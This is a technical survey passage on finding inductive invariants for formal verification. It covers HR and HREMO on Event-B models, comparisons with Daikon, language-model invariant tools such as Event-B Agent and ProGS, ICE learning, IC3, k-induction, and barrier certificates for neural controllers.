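HREMO can also miss a concept that it is able to express, because the concept is too far down the agenda. In one small example, the abstract model adds y to x in a single step, while the concrete model adds 1 at a time to a temporary variable, x_tmp, and counts the additions with n. The missing invariant is that x_tmp = x + n while the process is running. With only the failed proof to guide it, HREMO did not find this invariant in the usual 1,000 steps. It did once Llano Rodriguez narrowed the search with a refinement plan, a stored description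 of a common refinement pattern and the form of invariant that goes with it.

### Invariants that the filters discarded

In the flash file system, HR found invariants that the provers needed and HREMO then threw them away. The third model of the system distinguishes the logical address of a page from its physical address, with a function trans_func that translates one into the other. A missing invariant says that looking up a page by its logical address gives the same content as translating the address and looking it up physically:

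```
r ∈ dom(trans_func)  ⇒  flash(r) = flash2(trans_func(r))
```

HR conjectured this invariant, but the filter against repeated variables removed it because trans_func occurs on both sides of the implication. Two invariants of the seventh Mondex model have the same problem. They require an old record of a purse's current transfer to agree with a new record wherever the new record has an entry, so the new record has to appear in both the condition and the conclusion.

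That filter is hard to justify on the evidence. It removed only 20 of 227 conjectures in the first round of the run described above, and it blocked invariants needed in two of the five unsolved steps. Llano Rodriguez suggested that it might be more useful on larger systems and considered letting HREMO switch it off. She also tried building the restriction into HR so that it never forms concepts with repeated variables. This cut the 7,296 conjectures to 742, but HR would then never produce invariants like the one about page contents, so no one could inspect them.

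Two further invariants of the flash system fell to the proof test:

```
programmed_pages2 = trans_func[programmed_pages]
dom(flash2) = programmed_pages2
```

Under the first equation, the programmed physical pages are the translations of the programmed logical pages. Under the second, they are also the pages with stored content. One failed proof obligation needs both equations to connect the logical pages to the stored content. HREMO adds one conjecture at a time and checks whether the proof then succeeds. Neither equation completes the proof alone, so HREMO rejects both.

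Testing conjectures in pairs would fix this particular case but require many more tests. In the first Mondex round, 102 conjectures reached the proof test, and they form 5,151 pairs. An obligation that needs three invariants would require testing over 170,000 triples. The difficulty arises because the proof test records only success or failure, so a conjecture that gets the prover halfway to a proof counts the same as an irrelevant one.

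### When no proof fails

The method's main limit is that it searches only where a proof has failed, which is why it missed the one-way rule, a = 0 ∨ c = 0, in the bridge model. HR ran on that refinement because the gluing invariant was also missing, and it could have produced the rule as a non-existence conjecture. But the proof test would have rejected the rule because it discharges neither of the failed obligations.

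The gap is widest in the last bridge refinement, which adds sensors and physical cars. The published model has 23 invariants for this step, not counting types. Seven obligations failed without them, and HREMO discharged all seven with only five invariants. Three of the five require an active sensor to have a car to detect. For example, when the sensor at the island end is on, at least one car must be on the bridge heading for the island. The other two require a light to be green when a message signals that a car has just passed it.

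Llano Rodriguez explains the missing 18 as new requirements. They relate the cars physically on the bridge to the numbers the controller keeps. The models above don't make this distinction, so no refinement proof depends on the new requirements. These links are important for safety because a controller whose count has drifted from the real number of cars can satisfy every rule about its own variables and still let too many cars onto the bridge.

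Two similar cases are easy to miss in the results table. No proof failed in the last two steps of the flash file system, so she recorded the method as not applicable, but the published models have two and four invariants for those steps.

Removing the proof test would let such properties through, but the user would have had to read 102 conjectures instead of six in the first Mondex round. A failed proof identifies a fact that some proof needs, and requirements are often not needed by any proof. But once an engineer writes a requirement as an invariant, it creates its own proof obligations. If those proofs fail, HREMO can look for supporting facts, as it did in the second and third Mondex rounds.

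### The comparison with Daikon

Daikon was the best-known tool for finding invariants from recorded runs. It runs an ordinary program, records the values of the variables and reports properties that held throughout. The manual, Daikon (2025), gives examples such as y = 2*x+3 and "array a is sorted". Daikon finds these properties by filling a list of templates with the program's variables and deleting every instance that a recorded value contradicts, and it doesn't use failed proofs.

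To compare HREMO with Daikon, Llano Rodriguez translated the first two bridge refinements into Java. Each event became a method, each guard became a condition, and a loop called methods at random for 1,000 steps. Excluding type invariants, the two refinements have nine invariants that hold throughout the run. HREMO found six of them and Daikon found none.

| Refinement | Invariants | HREMO | Daikon |
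|---|---|---|---|
| bridge added | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| traffic lights added | 7 | 5 | 0 |

HREMO missed the one-way rule in the first refinement. In the second, it missed the conditions that the mainland light is green only if there is room for another car and that the island light is green only if there is a car on the island.

Daikon came close to the gluing invariant. Llano Rodriguez wrote the Java program in two ways, with the guards inside the methods or in the loop that calls them. With the guards in the loop, Daikon found that n = a + b and c = 0 whenever the method for leaving the mainland starts. Together these imply n = a + b + c, but only at that point in the program. With the guards inside the methods, Daikon didn't get even that result, because the method then also starts in states where its guard is false. HREMO works from states of the Event-B model, so it isn't affected by where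 a program checks its guards.

Some of Daikon's output was false. For the first refinement, with d set to 10, it reported a < d. But ten cars can leave the mainland before any reaches the island, and then a = d. This evidently never happened in the random run. HR could produce the same false claim from the same trace, but the claim would then fail its preservation proof.

The score of six to none still overstates the difference. Llano Rodriguez ran Daikon with its default settings and also tried a splitter file, which makes Daikon look for properties that hold under a given condition. She believed that an expert could configure Daikon to find these invariants. HREMO needs no such expertise because it configures itself, but its heuristics had been developed on these same two refinements, which gave it an advantage. Daikon is also good at describing what is true before and after each method,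 which HREMO is not designed to do.

Better settings might not have helped Daikon find the gluing invariant. Nguyen, Kapur and colleagues (2014) note in *DIG* that Daikon detects linear relations among at most three variables, and n = a + b + c has four. Llano Rodriguez had chosen the bridge partly because she expected its invariants to fit Daikon's templates. According to the manual, users can add new kinds of property and new derived variables, so a programmer could extend Daikon to cover the gluing invariant.

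DIG, the tool that Nguyen and colleagues built, removes that limit for numerical equations. It writes down an equation with unknown coefficients and solves for them from the trace. On the bridge the equation would be

```
k0 + k1·n + k2·a + k3·b + k4·c = 0
```

Suppose the gluing invariant has the form k0 + k1·n + k2·a + k3·b + k4·c = 0. The state with no cars gives k0 = 0. The three states with one car, one for each place it can be, give k1 + k2 = 0, k1 + k3 = 0 and k1 + k4 = 0. The only solutions are multiples of n − a − b − c = 0, so four recorded states are enough to find the invariant. HREMO's success on this equation is therefore weak evidence that theory formation is necessary. The traffic-light invariants are stronger evidence because they are implications about colours rather than equations between numbers.

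### A faster HR

HR3, the later version that Colton and colleagues tested on a Mondex refinement, changed how fast the search ran more than what it could find. Like the refinement followed above, this one involved three rounds and nine invariants. HR3 formed concepts and conjectures about 57 times faster than HR, not counting the time it saved by replacing the theorem prover with random data.

Most of HR's work had gone into material that nobody would read. HR3 stores each table as a list of integers, with a short record of how it built the table. It writes out definitions and looks for implications only when a user asks. It also records every construction that led to a table, so one concept no longer hides another that has the same table. The user sets how many layers of alternatives it unpacks.

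In the test, HR3 found only five of the nine required invariants with one layer, in about 2.5 seconds. With two layers it found all nine, but it had to produce 59,031 conjectures to do so. Removing conjectures with repeated variables and those HR3 judged redundant left between 783 and 928, depending on how much random data it used. HR had left an average of 363 per session.

HR3 produced all nine invariants in a single session, without input from the later rounds of failed proofs. Generating candidates had become easy, but the later failures were still needed to pick out the nine from roughly eight hundred.

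HR3 also has production rules for floating-point numbers, which HR handled badly and which any model of a physical system would need. The Mondex test did not use these rules. It covered a refinement that HR had already solved, so it does not show whether HR3 can handle the sums and inverse relations that HREMO failed on elsewhere.

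## What changes when a language model proposes the invariants?

HR missed several Mondex invariants because it had no production rule that could build them. A language model can write any formula the notation allows, including sums and inverse relations, and it needs no table of examples. But it can also write a formula that the first few steps of a run would refute, or one that completes a proof for the wrong reason.

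*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write a whole Event-B model, including the events, the invariants and each refinement, from a requirements document in ordinary English. It then repairs the model until the proofs succeed or it runs out of attempts. HREMO's task is much smaller because it starts from a finished model that lacks invariants.

### From a requirements document to a proved model

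One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the smallest value of a function f on the numbers 0 to n − 1. A single call to a language model first divides the requirements among refinement steps. In this example, the abstract model gets only the final condition, that f(j) is the smallest value. The refinement adds the search, with a scanning index i and a flag called searching.

The same call proposes gluing invariants in words, before either model exists. For this example it proposes that, during the search, f(j) is the smallest value examined so far. When the system writes the refined model, it turns the sentence into a formula:

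```
searching = TRUE ∧ 1 ≤ i ∧ i ≤ n
   ⇒  j ∈ 0..(i−1) ∧ f(j) = min(f[0..(i−1)])
```

HR could not have formed this invariant because min takes a set as its input, as does the sum that HR could not handle in the second Mondex model.

ProB then looks for a counterexample within chosen bounds, and the provers first attempt the obligations that concern the gluing invariant. Event-B Agent accepts the invariant only if it passes both tests.

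When a proof fails, the system matches the failed obligation against seven categories of repair rules, which Wang and colleagues based on their experience of proving obligations by hand. For example, if an obligation fails because f(j) has no value when j lies outside the domain of f, the rules suggest strengthening the guard or invariant that contains f(j). The system passes the suggestions to a language model, which picks one small edit from a fixed list, such as strengthening a single guard, and fills in the formula. The system reruns every proof after changing the Event-B model, and it keeps a series of edits only if together they discharge the obligation.

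Two repairs to the search program show how different these edits can be. In the first, the concrete event for an empty function assigned 0 to j, while its abstract version left j unchanged. The refinement proof therefore required j to be 0 already. Event-B Agent added the invariant n = 0 ⇒ j = 0, and the provers verified that every event preserves it. HREMO looks for invariants of this kind.

The second repair concerned a requirement that j is 0 when i is 1. The proof failed on a step from i = 0 to i = 1, which never happens in a run because i starts at 1. That step was a counterexample to induction, and Event-B Agent removed it by adding the guard 1 ≤ i to the event.

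That guard is harmless, but it is a riskier repair than an invariant. An invariant 1 ≤ i would add preservation obligations, which would fail if i could ever be 0. A guard only restricts when the event can happen, so nobody has to prove that it holds whenever the event is needed.

Wang and colleagues tested Event-B Agent with GPT-5 on 27 systems, including many of Abrial's classic examples, which may have been in GPT-5's training data. The finished models had an average of 182 obligations each, and Event-B Agent discharged 97.86 per cent of them. GPT-5 with automatic provers but no repair loop discharged 89.20 per cent. Event-B Agent fulfilled 93.79 per cent of requirements and GPT-5 with provers 68.96 per cent, where a requirement counted as fulfilled if the model contained it and all its obligations were discharged. Event-B Agent took about 74 minutes and 57 language-model calls per system.

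The overall rate is less informative about gluing invariants, because most obligations don't concern refinement. Event-B Agent discharged 92.56 per cent of the refinement obligations, but only 82.13 per cent on the nine most complex systems. Without the repair guidance, the rate on those nine fell to 46.53 per cent.

### A guard that assumes the list is sorted

All of these scores reward successful proofs, but a useless Event-B model can also score well. An event's guard is a hypothesis in its preservation proofs, so if the guard is always false, the event never happens and the proofs succeed for any invariant.

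Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches*, looked for this problem by also comparing each model's behaviour with execution traces from a reference model. The team includes four of Event-B Agent's six authors. They reran Event-B Agent on the 27 systems with a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 mini, alongside a basic agent that repairs syntax errors and model-checking failures but ignores proofs. Event-B Agent scored higher than the basic agent on requirement fulfilment (0.941 against 0.778) but lower on agreement with the reference traces (0.487 against 0.629).

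Their selection-sort example shows how both can happen. The program keeps a sorted part at the front of a list g and an unsorted part behind it, starting at position k. It finds the smallest element in the unsorted part, at position l, swaps it into position k, and moves k forward by one. One invariant is that the front part is always sorted.

The preservation proof for the swap fails because the hypotheses don't include g(k−1) < g(l), the condition that the new element is larger than the last one already in place. Event-B Agent's repair added guards that allow the swap only when the smallest remaining element is already at the front of the unsorted part. The swap is then impossible for the list 2, 3, 1, and the algorithm gets stuck. It finishes only on lists that are already sorted. A stuck run doesn't violate the requirement that the whole list be sorted, because that requirement applies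 only when the algorithm terminates.

The better repair would have been to add the missing invariant that every element of the sorted part is smaller than every element of the unsorted part. This invariant directly implies g(k−1) < g(l), and the swap preserves it because the program always moves the smallest remaining element. HREMO might not find this invariant, but it could not make Event-B Agent's mistake, because it adds only invariants, which must themselves be proved. Some of Event-B Agent's repair rules add axioms, which are as risky as added guards because provers assume them.

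### Checking that no case is missing

The second paper's own system, ProGS, arranges the events in a tree that its authors call a proof sketch. Each inner node has a condition, and its children split that condition into cases. Each leaf also has an action and becomes an event. Before ProGS writes the model, it checks two things at every inner node:

```
parent's condition   ⇒  child 1's condition ∨ child 2's condition ∨ …
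each child's condition  ⇒  parent's condition
```

The first check catches repairs that make a child's condition too strong. Some states that the parent covers then no longer belong to any child, and the check fails at that node. An ordinary deadlock proof, like the one for the first bridge model, covers all the guards at once, so when it fails, it is hard to tell which guard to change.

In the sorting example, ProGS also added the condition g(k−1) < g(l), with an exception for an empty front part. But it then added separate cases for states where the condition is false, so that some case always applies. It did not find the missing invariant and could not have added one at that stage, because ProGS fixes the invariants before it builds the tree.

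ProGS also uses the tree to group failures. If all the leaves below a node fail to preserve the same invariant, the fault may lie in a condition they share, so a language model repairs the whole subtree together. Event-B Agent instead handles failed obligations one at a time. ProGS needed 2.37 language-model calls for each obligation its repairs discharged, while Event-B Agent needed 7.15. ProGS reduced its undischarged obligations from 120 to 38, and Event-B Agent reduced its own from 132 to 71. Grouping also helped in a different task. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), counterexamples helped language models learn regular expressions, especially when a verifier had clustered the counterexamples.

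| System | Obligations discharged | Requirements fulfilled | Agreement with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 0.952 | 0.778 | 0.629 |
| Event-B Agent | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.487 |
| ProGS | 0.967 | 0.903 | 0.697 |
| ProGS without the tree checks | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.600 |
| ProGS without subtree repair | 0.953 | 0.860 | 0.608 |
| ProGS without either | 0.958 | 0.872 | 0.555 |

The fourth row is better evidence of over-restriction than the gap between the basic agent and Event-B Agent, because those two differ in many ways besides their use of proofs. Removing only the tree checks improved both proof scores but made the behaviour worse. However, the differences are not large given the sample of 27 systems, with three test cases each, and a single language model. ProGS's lower fulfilment score is also partly due to its fixed invariants, which prevent it from adding simple lemmas that a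 prover needs.

### Benchmarks with a fixed program

Most research on language models and invariants gives the model a finished program and a requirement and lets it add only invariants, so the model cannot tamper with guards. Some older tests have become too easy. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) combined reasoning models with a solver and solved every problem in the Code2Inv benchmark.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder and better-designed test, with 866 C programs with loops taken from a software verification competition. The language model proposes one invariant per program, and a verifier called UAutomizer checks whether it is true and whether it helps to prove the requirement. Suppose the requirement is that x never equals 700 at the end. The invariant x > 0 may be true but doesn't help, whereas "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" proves the requirement.

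GPT-5.2, the strongest of the nine models Wei and colleagues tested, produced verified invariants for 710 of the 866 programs. But UAutomizer can also find invariants by itself. With a limit of 60 seconds, GPT-5.2's suggestions helped it solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, they helped it solve only one. Wei and colleagues also examined 50 of the cases in which the verifier ran out of time. In 19 of them the proposed invariant only restated the requirement, in nine it was a trivial fact such as a bound on a variable, and in only seven was it false.

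*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that is closer to Event-B. The benchmark's 29 protocols let networked computers elect a leader, share a lock or commit a transaction. Each protocol is a set of variables changed by conditional steps, and the task is to find an inductive invariant that implies a given safety requirement. Cao and colleagues searched for invariants on small instances, then proved that all the ones they found were inductive for protocols of any size.

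Claude Opus 4.6 working alone, with an error report after each failed attempt, solved 23 of the 29. On a transaction commit protocol, it ran out of time after 44 attempts. Its candidates had 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but a counterexample to the whole candidate didn't show which clause was at fault.

The same language model solved all 29 protocols when used inside IC3, an established verification algorithm that builds an invariant one clause at a time. IC3 finds a state from which the system could break the requirement and works backwards as far as it can. The language model then only has to suggest clauses that exclude the state where the search ends. The transaction protocol now took two calls and less than three minutes. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, solved 27 protocols with IC3.

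IC3PO, a symbolic tool that uses no language model, solved 26, often much faster. The language model's advantage was therefore on the three hardest protocols. One of these is based on MongoDB's replication system, and the search for its invariant took 75 minutes. The invariant includes the condition that, for any two servers s and t, every majority group in s's configuration must contain a server whose election term is at least t's or whose configuration is newer than s's.

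### HR and language models compared

None of these studies ran HR on the same problems, so any comparison is indirect. The clearest difference is vocabulary, because HR is limited to what its production rules can build. Endive, another tool in the protocol study, is similarly restricted because it combines predicates that an expert writes for each protocol. Cao and colleagues gave it 38 predicates for the MongoDB protocol and it still failed. A language model needs no such list, but it doesn't always propose something new, as the restated requirements in Quokka show.

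A language model also proposes far fewer candidates at a time. In some of the experiments by Llano and colleagues, HR made between 3,000 and 12,000 conjectures per run, and HREMO's filters had to find the few useful ones. In the protocol study, the language model returned 10 to 15 clauses per call, few enough to check each one thoroughly. But its next call may return only variations of the same ideas, whereas a longer HR run works through more combinations. Some systems therefore fall back on a mechanical method, such as the decision-tree learner in *LimICE* (2026).

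HR needs traces, so it can't start until there is a model to run, but Event-B Agent used a language model to propose gluing invariants from the requirements alone. HR's conjectures at least agree with every recorded state, while a language model's may not. Cao and colleagues guarded against this by testing each clause against the reachable states of a small instance.

Traces can also yield candidates quickly. DistAI, which enumerates candidates from simulation runs, solved 13 of the 29 protocols. It solved several of them in about a second, while the language model with IC3 took a minute or more on the same protocols. Fifteen of DistAI's 16 failures were tool errors, so its total is not a fair measure of how well traces work.

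HREMO takes only two things from a failed obligation, its symbols and whether a conjecture completes the proof. A language model can use much more. In *InvWeaver*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the extra information helps on 152 C programs, including textbook sorting and graph-search algorithms. Their system works backwards through the code from the failed obligation to calculate what would have to be true earlier for the proof to succeed. It then gives the language model that condition as a target, together with the invariants of any neighbouring loops that the proof depends on.

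One of their programs sorts a list with two nested loops. The outer loop's invariant says that the front part of the list is sorted, and its proof fails because the inner loop's invariants are too weak. The inner loop moves a new element leftwards by swapping it past larger ones. The first missing fact is that the stretch from this moving element to the end of the front part is sorted. Adding it causes a new failure inside the inner loop, which leads to the second missing fact, that nothing to the left of the moving element is larger than anything to its right. In HREMO's rounds on Mondex, each new invariant also exposed the need for another.

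With this feedback, GPT-5.5 solved 140 of the 152 programs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 117. When the feedback listed only which invariants had failed, they solved 110 and 76. That version of the system also lacked the procedure for repairing neighbouring loops together, so the difference in feedback may not account for the whole drop.

A language model can also generate an explanation of why a proof should have succeeded, and a solver can check it. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this. In the paper's example, a loop runs while j ≤ m, and the model's explanation included the step that j must equal m + 1 when the loop stops. The solver rejected that step because the loop's exit condition guarantees only j > m. Given this error as feedback, the model added the missing invariant j ≤ m +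 1.

Using GPT-4.1, the tool solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five attempts. Two tools that instead return counterexamples solved 414 and 409. HREMO has no comparable feedback because HR does not produce arguments for its conjectures that a solver could check.

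## How much information does a failed induction proof carry?

When a solver fails to prove that every step preserves a candidate invariant, it can often return a counterexample to induction: a state s that satisfies the candidate and a successor s′ that does not. This pair proves that the candidate is not inductive, but it does not determine how to repair it. A better candidate could exclude s, so the step no longer starts inside the invariant, or admit s′, so the step no longer leaves it.

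Suppose an integer x starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every step, and we want to prove that x is never 7. The candidate invariant x ≤ 4 is true at the start and rules out 7, but the steps from 3 to 5 and from 4 to 6 both violate it. The first step requires excluding 3, because 3 leads to 5 and then to 7. The second requires admitting 6, because the system reaches 4. The pairs alone don't show which repair is needed, so we have to follow the steps further, forwards to 7 or backwards to 0. A candidate that failed on the step from 9 to 11 could be repaired either way, since the system never reaches 9 and could not get from there to 7.

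### Why excluding states one by one never ends

The simplest way to use these failures is to exclude the first state every time. For the candidate x ≠ 7, the solver returns the step from 5 to 7, so we add x ≠ 5. The next failures are the steps from 3 to 5, from 1 to 3, and from −1 to 1. Every exclusion is correct, because all these numbers lead to 7, but there is always a lower odd number to exclude, so this never ends. If we instead start from x = 0 and admit the second state every time, we add 2, 4, 6 and so on forever.

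The concept "even" completes the proof at once, because zero is even, adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 7 is odd.

The proof also works without evenness if we combine the exclusions of 1, 3, 5 and 7 with x ≥ 0, which is inductive and excludes −1. But this proof gets longer as the forbidden number grows. If the property were that x is never 1,000,001, this proof would need 500,001 exclusions, while "x is even" would work unchanged. The failures identify states that the invariant must exclude, and the vocabulary determines how many of them a single statement can exclude. A program that can only write conditions of the form x ≠ c will not find an invariant here, however many failures it is given.

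### Learning from implications

Many programs learn invariants from examples of states the invariant must include and states it must exclude. Garg, Löding and colleagues (2014) argue in *ICE* that these two kinds of example are not enough, and they illustrate the problem with a short program.

The program scans a list of 100 numbers, using i for its current position. The number at position p is 1, and p is between 25 and 74. The program sets j to 1 whenever it finds a 1, and the task is to prove that j = 1 at the end. The invariant needed is that j = 1 whenever i > p.

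Examples from the beginning and end of the scan might lead a learner to propose that j = 1 whenever i > 50. This candidate agrees with all the examples but is not inductive. It allows the state i = 50, j = 0, p = 25, and the next step can lead to i = 51 with j still 0. The verifier has a pair of states but no basis for labelling either one. Some earlier systems picked a label anyway, but a wrong label can make the task impossible. For the counter, labelling 4 as a state to exclude would rule out every correct invariant.

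In ICE, short for examples, counter-examples and implications, the verifier returns the pair (s, s′) itself. The learner must then either exclude s from its formula or include both states. Implications can also combine with other examples. On the counter, 7 is forbidden, so the implication from 5 to 7 excludes 5, and the implication from 3 to 5 then excludes 3.

Because the verifier's answers involve no guessing, Garg and colleagues can ask whether a learner is certain to succeed eventually, whichever counterexamples it receives. If there are finitely many candidates and at least one is correct, a learner whose every new candidate agrees with all the examples so far never repeats a candidate and must reach a correct one. For integer variables, their tool tries simple combinations of inequalities first and gradually allows more complex ones. It solved all 34 programs in their comparison, each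 in at most 14.2 seconds, while a method that learned only from positive and negative examples failed on eight. The programs are small, though, and six need no invariant beyond "true".

Eventual success can still take impractically long. With inequalities alone, the tool would have to describe the counter's invariant as

```
x = 0  ∨  x = 2  ∨  x = 4  ∨  x = 6  ∨  x ≥ 8
```

For the property that x is never 1,000,001, the formula would have more than half a million cases.

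Learning is much faster when someone supplies a fixed list of n statements and the invariant is a conjunction of some of them. The learner starts with all n. When a step leads from a state that satisfies every remaining statement to one that doesn't, the learner deletes the statements that the second state violates. This is the only possible repair, because the first state also satisfies every weaker conjunction and so can't be excluded. Each failure removes at least one statement, so n + 1 rounds are enough, as *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017) notes. With 20 statements, the learner can search about a million conjunctions in at most 21 rounds. But someone still has to supply the statements the invariant needs, such as "even". *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (2022) addresses this by having the system generate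 the learner's vocabulary.

### How IC3 generalises from one state

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, builds its vocabulary from the failed proof. The method's inventor, Bradley, begins *Understanding IC3* with how people strengthen an invariant. They prove a small fact first and then use it as a hypothesis.

In one of his examples, x and y both start at 1, and each step replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x. The property to prove is y ≥ 1. Induction fails at the state x = −1, y = 1, because the next value of y is 0. The fact x ≥ 0 is inductive and excludes that state. If we assume x ≥ 0, the proof of y ≥ 1 succeeds, so y ≥ 1 is inductive relative to x ≥ 0.

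IC3 looks for such facts automatically. It was designed for hardware, where a state is a row of bits. Suppose x is a four-bit counter that returns to 0 after 14. The first counterexample to induction starts from 5, which is 0101 in binary. Excluding only 5 would begin the same list again, although with four bits the list would end after all eight odd numbers. IC3 instead drops bits from the description of the state, and each bit dropped excludes more states. It drops a bit only if the start state remains allowed and no step from the states considered so far leads into the excluded group.

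| Bits that remain | States excluded |
|---|---|
| 0101 | 5 |
| \_101 | 5, 13 |
| \_\_01 | 1, 5, 9, 13 |
| \_\_\_1 | every odd number |

IC3 can't drop the last bit as well, because that would exclude the start state. So one failure has produced the statement that x is even, which completes the proof. This works because a single bit determines whether x is even. If the state were described only as "x = 5", IC3 would have nothing to drop.

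The order in which IC3 drops bits matters. If it tries dropping the last bit first, it gets 010\_, which excludes 4 and 5. At this stage it has only considered steps from 0, which lead to 2, so the exclusion passes the check. But the system reaches 4 one step later.

IC3 can recover from this because it keeps a series of candidates, called frames, instead of a single one. Frame i contains every state that the system can reach in at most i steps. The exclusion of states 4 and 5 is correct for frame 1, but IC3 can't copy it to frame 2 because the system can step from state 2 to state 4. An overgeneralised exclusion therefore slows IC3 down but doesn't make the proof wrong. IC3 has found an inductive invariant when two neighbouring frames become identical.

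Frames also help with facts that depend on each other. IC3 can copy several exclusions forward together even if none could be copied alone. If it cannot exclude a state because an earlier state leads to it, it tries to exclude the earlier state next.

### Looking further back

Ordinary induction assumes that the property holds in one state and proves that it holds in the next. The k-induction algorithm instead assumes that the property holds in k consecutive states, and it checks the first k states of a run separately. If the proof fails, the algorithm increases k. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) contrasts this with IC3, which strengthens its hypothesis using predicates taken from particular counterexamples.

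A longer history can rule out an impossible state without any new concept. On the four-bit counter, the states leading to 7 are 9, 11, 13, 15, 1, 3 and 5, and the state before 9 is 7 itself. So no eight consecutive states can avoid 7 and then lead to it, and the proof succeeds when k is 8. On a 32-bit counter, k would have to be over two billion, whereas IC3 would only have to drop 31 bits. If x can be any integer, no k is large enough, because the odd numbers leading up to 7 go back forever.

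The bridge candidate c ≤ d also cannot be proved by k-induction if the only other hypotheses are the variables' types. If the island held enough cars, they could go home one at a time for any number of steps before d + 1 of them went onto the bridge together.

The two methods also work together. *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019) describes KAVY, which uses k-induction inside an IC3-style search and chooses k as it runs.

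### Counting the questions

Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, compare these approaches by the number of questions an algorithm has to ask about a system. They study systems with n Boolean variables and ask whether there is an inductive invariant that proves a given safety property and has at most polynomially many clauses in n. The algorithm knows the initial states and the forbidden states. It cannot read the rule for the system's steps, and learns about them only through queries of two kinds:

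```
inductiveness query:   α(s) ∧ step(s, s′)  ⇒  α(s′)
Hoare query:           α(s) ∧ step(s, s′)  ⇒  β(s′)
```

An inductiveness query, the kind ICE learners use, tests a whole candidate invariant α and returns a counterexample to induction if α is not inductive. A Hoare query lets the algorithm choose different conditions for the states before and after a transition. IC3 does this when it checks whether any state in one frame can reach a particular group of states in one step.

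Their first result is that even with Hoare queries, any algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, however much computing power it has between them. The proof uses systems built around a hidden formula with two inputs of k bits each. Such a system tries every value of the first input and is safe only if one of them makes the formula true for all values of the second. A failed query may reveal the formula's value for just one combination of inputs, so after fewer than 2ᵏ queries, the answers can still fit both a safe system and an unsafe one. These systems have 2k + 3 variables, so one with 43 variables can require over a million queries. A better way of generalising from the same answers would not help, because they don't contain enough information to determine whether the system is safe.

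For the second result, Feldman and colleagues construct a class of systems on which a simplified IC3 needs polynomially many Hoare queries, while every algorithm restricted to inductiveness queries needs exponentially many. In the safe systems of this class, every reachable state is at most one step from the start. A Hoare query can therefore check whether a step from the start leads to s, which settles whether to exclude s or admit s′. An inductiveness query cannot test s separately.

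A harder version of the parity problem illustrates the difference. An n-bit number starts at 0 and grows by even amounts, and n further bits, fixed for the whole run, determine which position holds its lowest bit. The property to prove is that the number's bits are never all 1. Excluding states one at a time takes exponentially many queries, although an invariant with n clauses exists. The simplified IC3 finds it in n² queries.

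A related result shows how this ambiguity can affect how many wrong guesses an algorithm makes while learning a formula. For one class of formulas, an algorithm can succeed with a subexponential number of wrong guesses if each one returns a state labelled as inside or outside the target. The number becomes exponential if a wrong guess may return only an implication between two states.

These results don't show that IC3 is always faster than ICE. The lower bounds assume that the solver may return the least helpful counterexample each time, and real systems can be much easier than the ones constructed to prove the bounds. A later paper, *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (2020), identifies conditions on the states around an invariant's boundary that make some classes of invariants efficient to find.

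### What HREMO reads and what it ignores

These lower bounds do not apply directly to HREMO, because it reads the failed formula. A counterexample gives a value for every variable in the model without showing which ones matter. The failed Mondex obligation about purse status contained idleFP and statusF, the two variables that the missing invariant had to relate, and HREMO used their presence to rank the right concept first.

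Reading the formula is no guarantee of success, however. Feldman and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a short invariant exists is computationally hard when the algorithm can read everything. And the useful concept may not appear in the formula. For the integer counter, the failed obligation is

```
x ≠ 7  ⊢  x + 2 ≠ 7
```

The symbols in the failed proof suggest an invariant involving x and addition, but they don't suggest evenness. The recorded values 0, 2, 4 and 6 are all even, but a program can use that fact only if it can form the concept of evenness.

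HREMO's proof test resembles a Hoare query, since it adds a conjecture to the hypotheses and checks whether a different statement, the failed goal, now follows. But HREMO keeps only the yes-or-no answer. Its examples all come from the trace, so HREMO has examples of states the invariant must include but none of states it must exclude.

Using the counterexamples could fix one of HREMO's failures. On the flash file system, HREMO rejected two equations because neither completed a proof alone. Since the two together imply the goal, any state that satisfies the hypotheses but not the goal must violate at least one of them. A filter that kept conjectures excluding such a state would therefore keep at least one of the equations. If HREMO added that equation and the proof still failed, the next counterexample would have to violate the other. HREMO could then find both equations without testing every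 pair of conjectures. But many irrelevant conjectures might exclude the same state, so HREMO would need some other way to choose among them.

It would also need a prover or model finder that returns such states, but a prover that stops without an answer returns none. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* handles that case by turning information about what the prover could not prove into constraints on which statements the next candidate may contain. An ICE learner can then treat those constraints as positive, negative and implication examples.

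## What replaces the failed proof obligation when the controller is a neural network?

The obligation hardly changes, because every step from a state inside the invariant must still lead to a state inside it. An Event-B invariant is a short statement about named variables, and a prover checks it symbolically. For a neural controller, the invariant is usually a numerical function, often a second neural network, and the checker is a program that calculates bounds or searches for a state that breaks the condition. When the check fails, it gives the search for an invariant a state, a region of states or nothing.

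### An invariant written as a function

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. For a system that moves in discrete steps, with s′ for the state that follows s in the closed loop, B has to satisfy three conditions:

```
1.  s is an initial state   ⇒  B(s) ≤ 0
2.  s is an unsafe state    ⇒  B(s) > 0
3.  B(s) ≤ 0                ⇒  B(s′) ≤ 0
```

Let I(s) stand for B(s) ≤ 0. The first condition means that I holds at the start. The third is I(s) ⇒ I(s′), and since s′ is f(s, controller(observation(s))), this is the same preservation formula as before. The second ensures that no unsafe state satisfies I. A barrier certificate is therefore an inductive invariant that implies the safety requirement.

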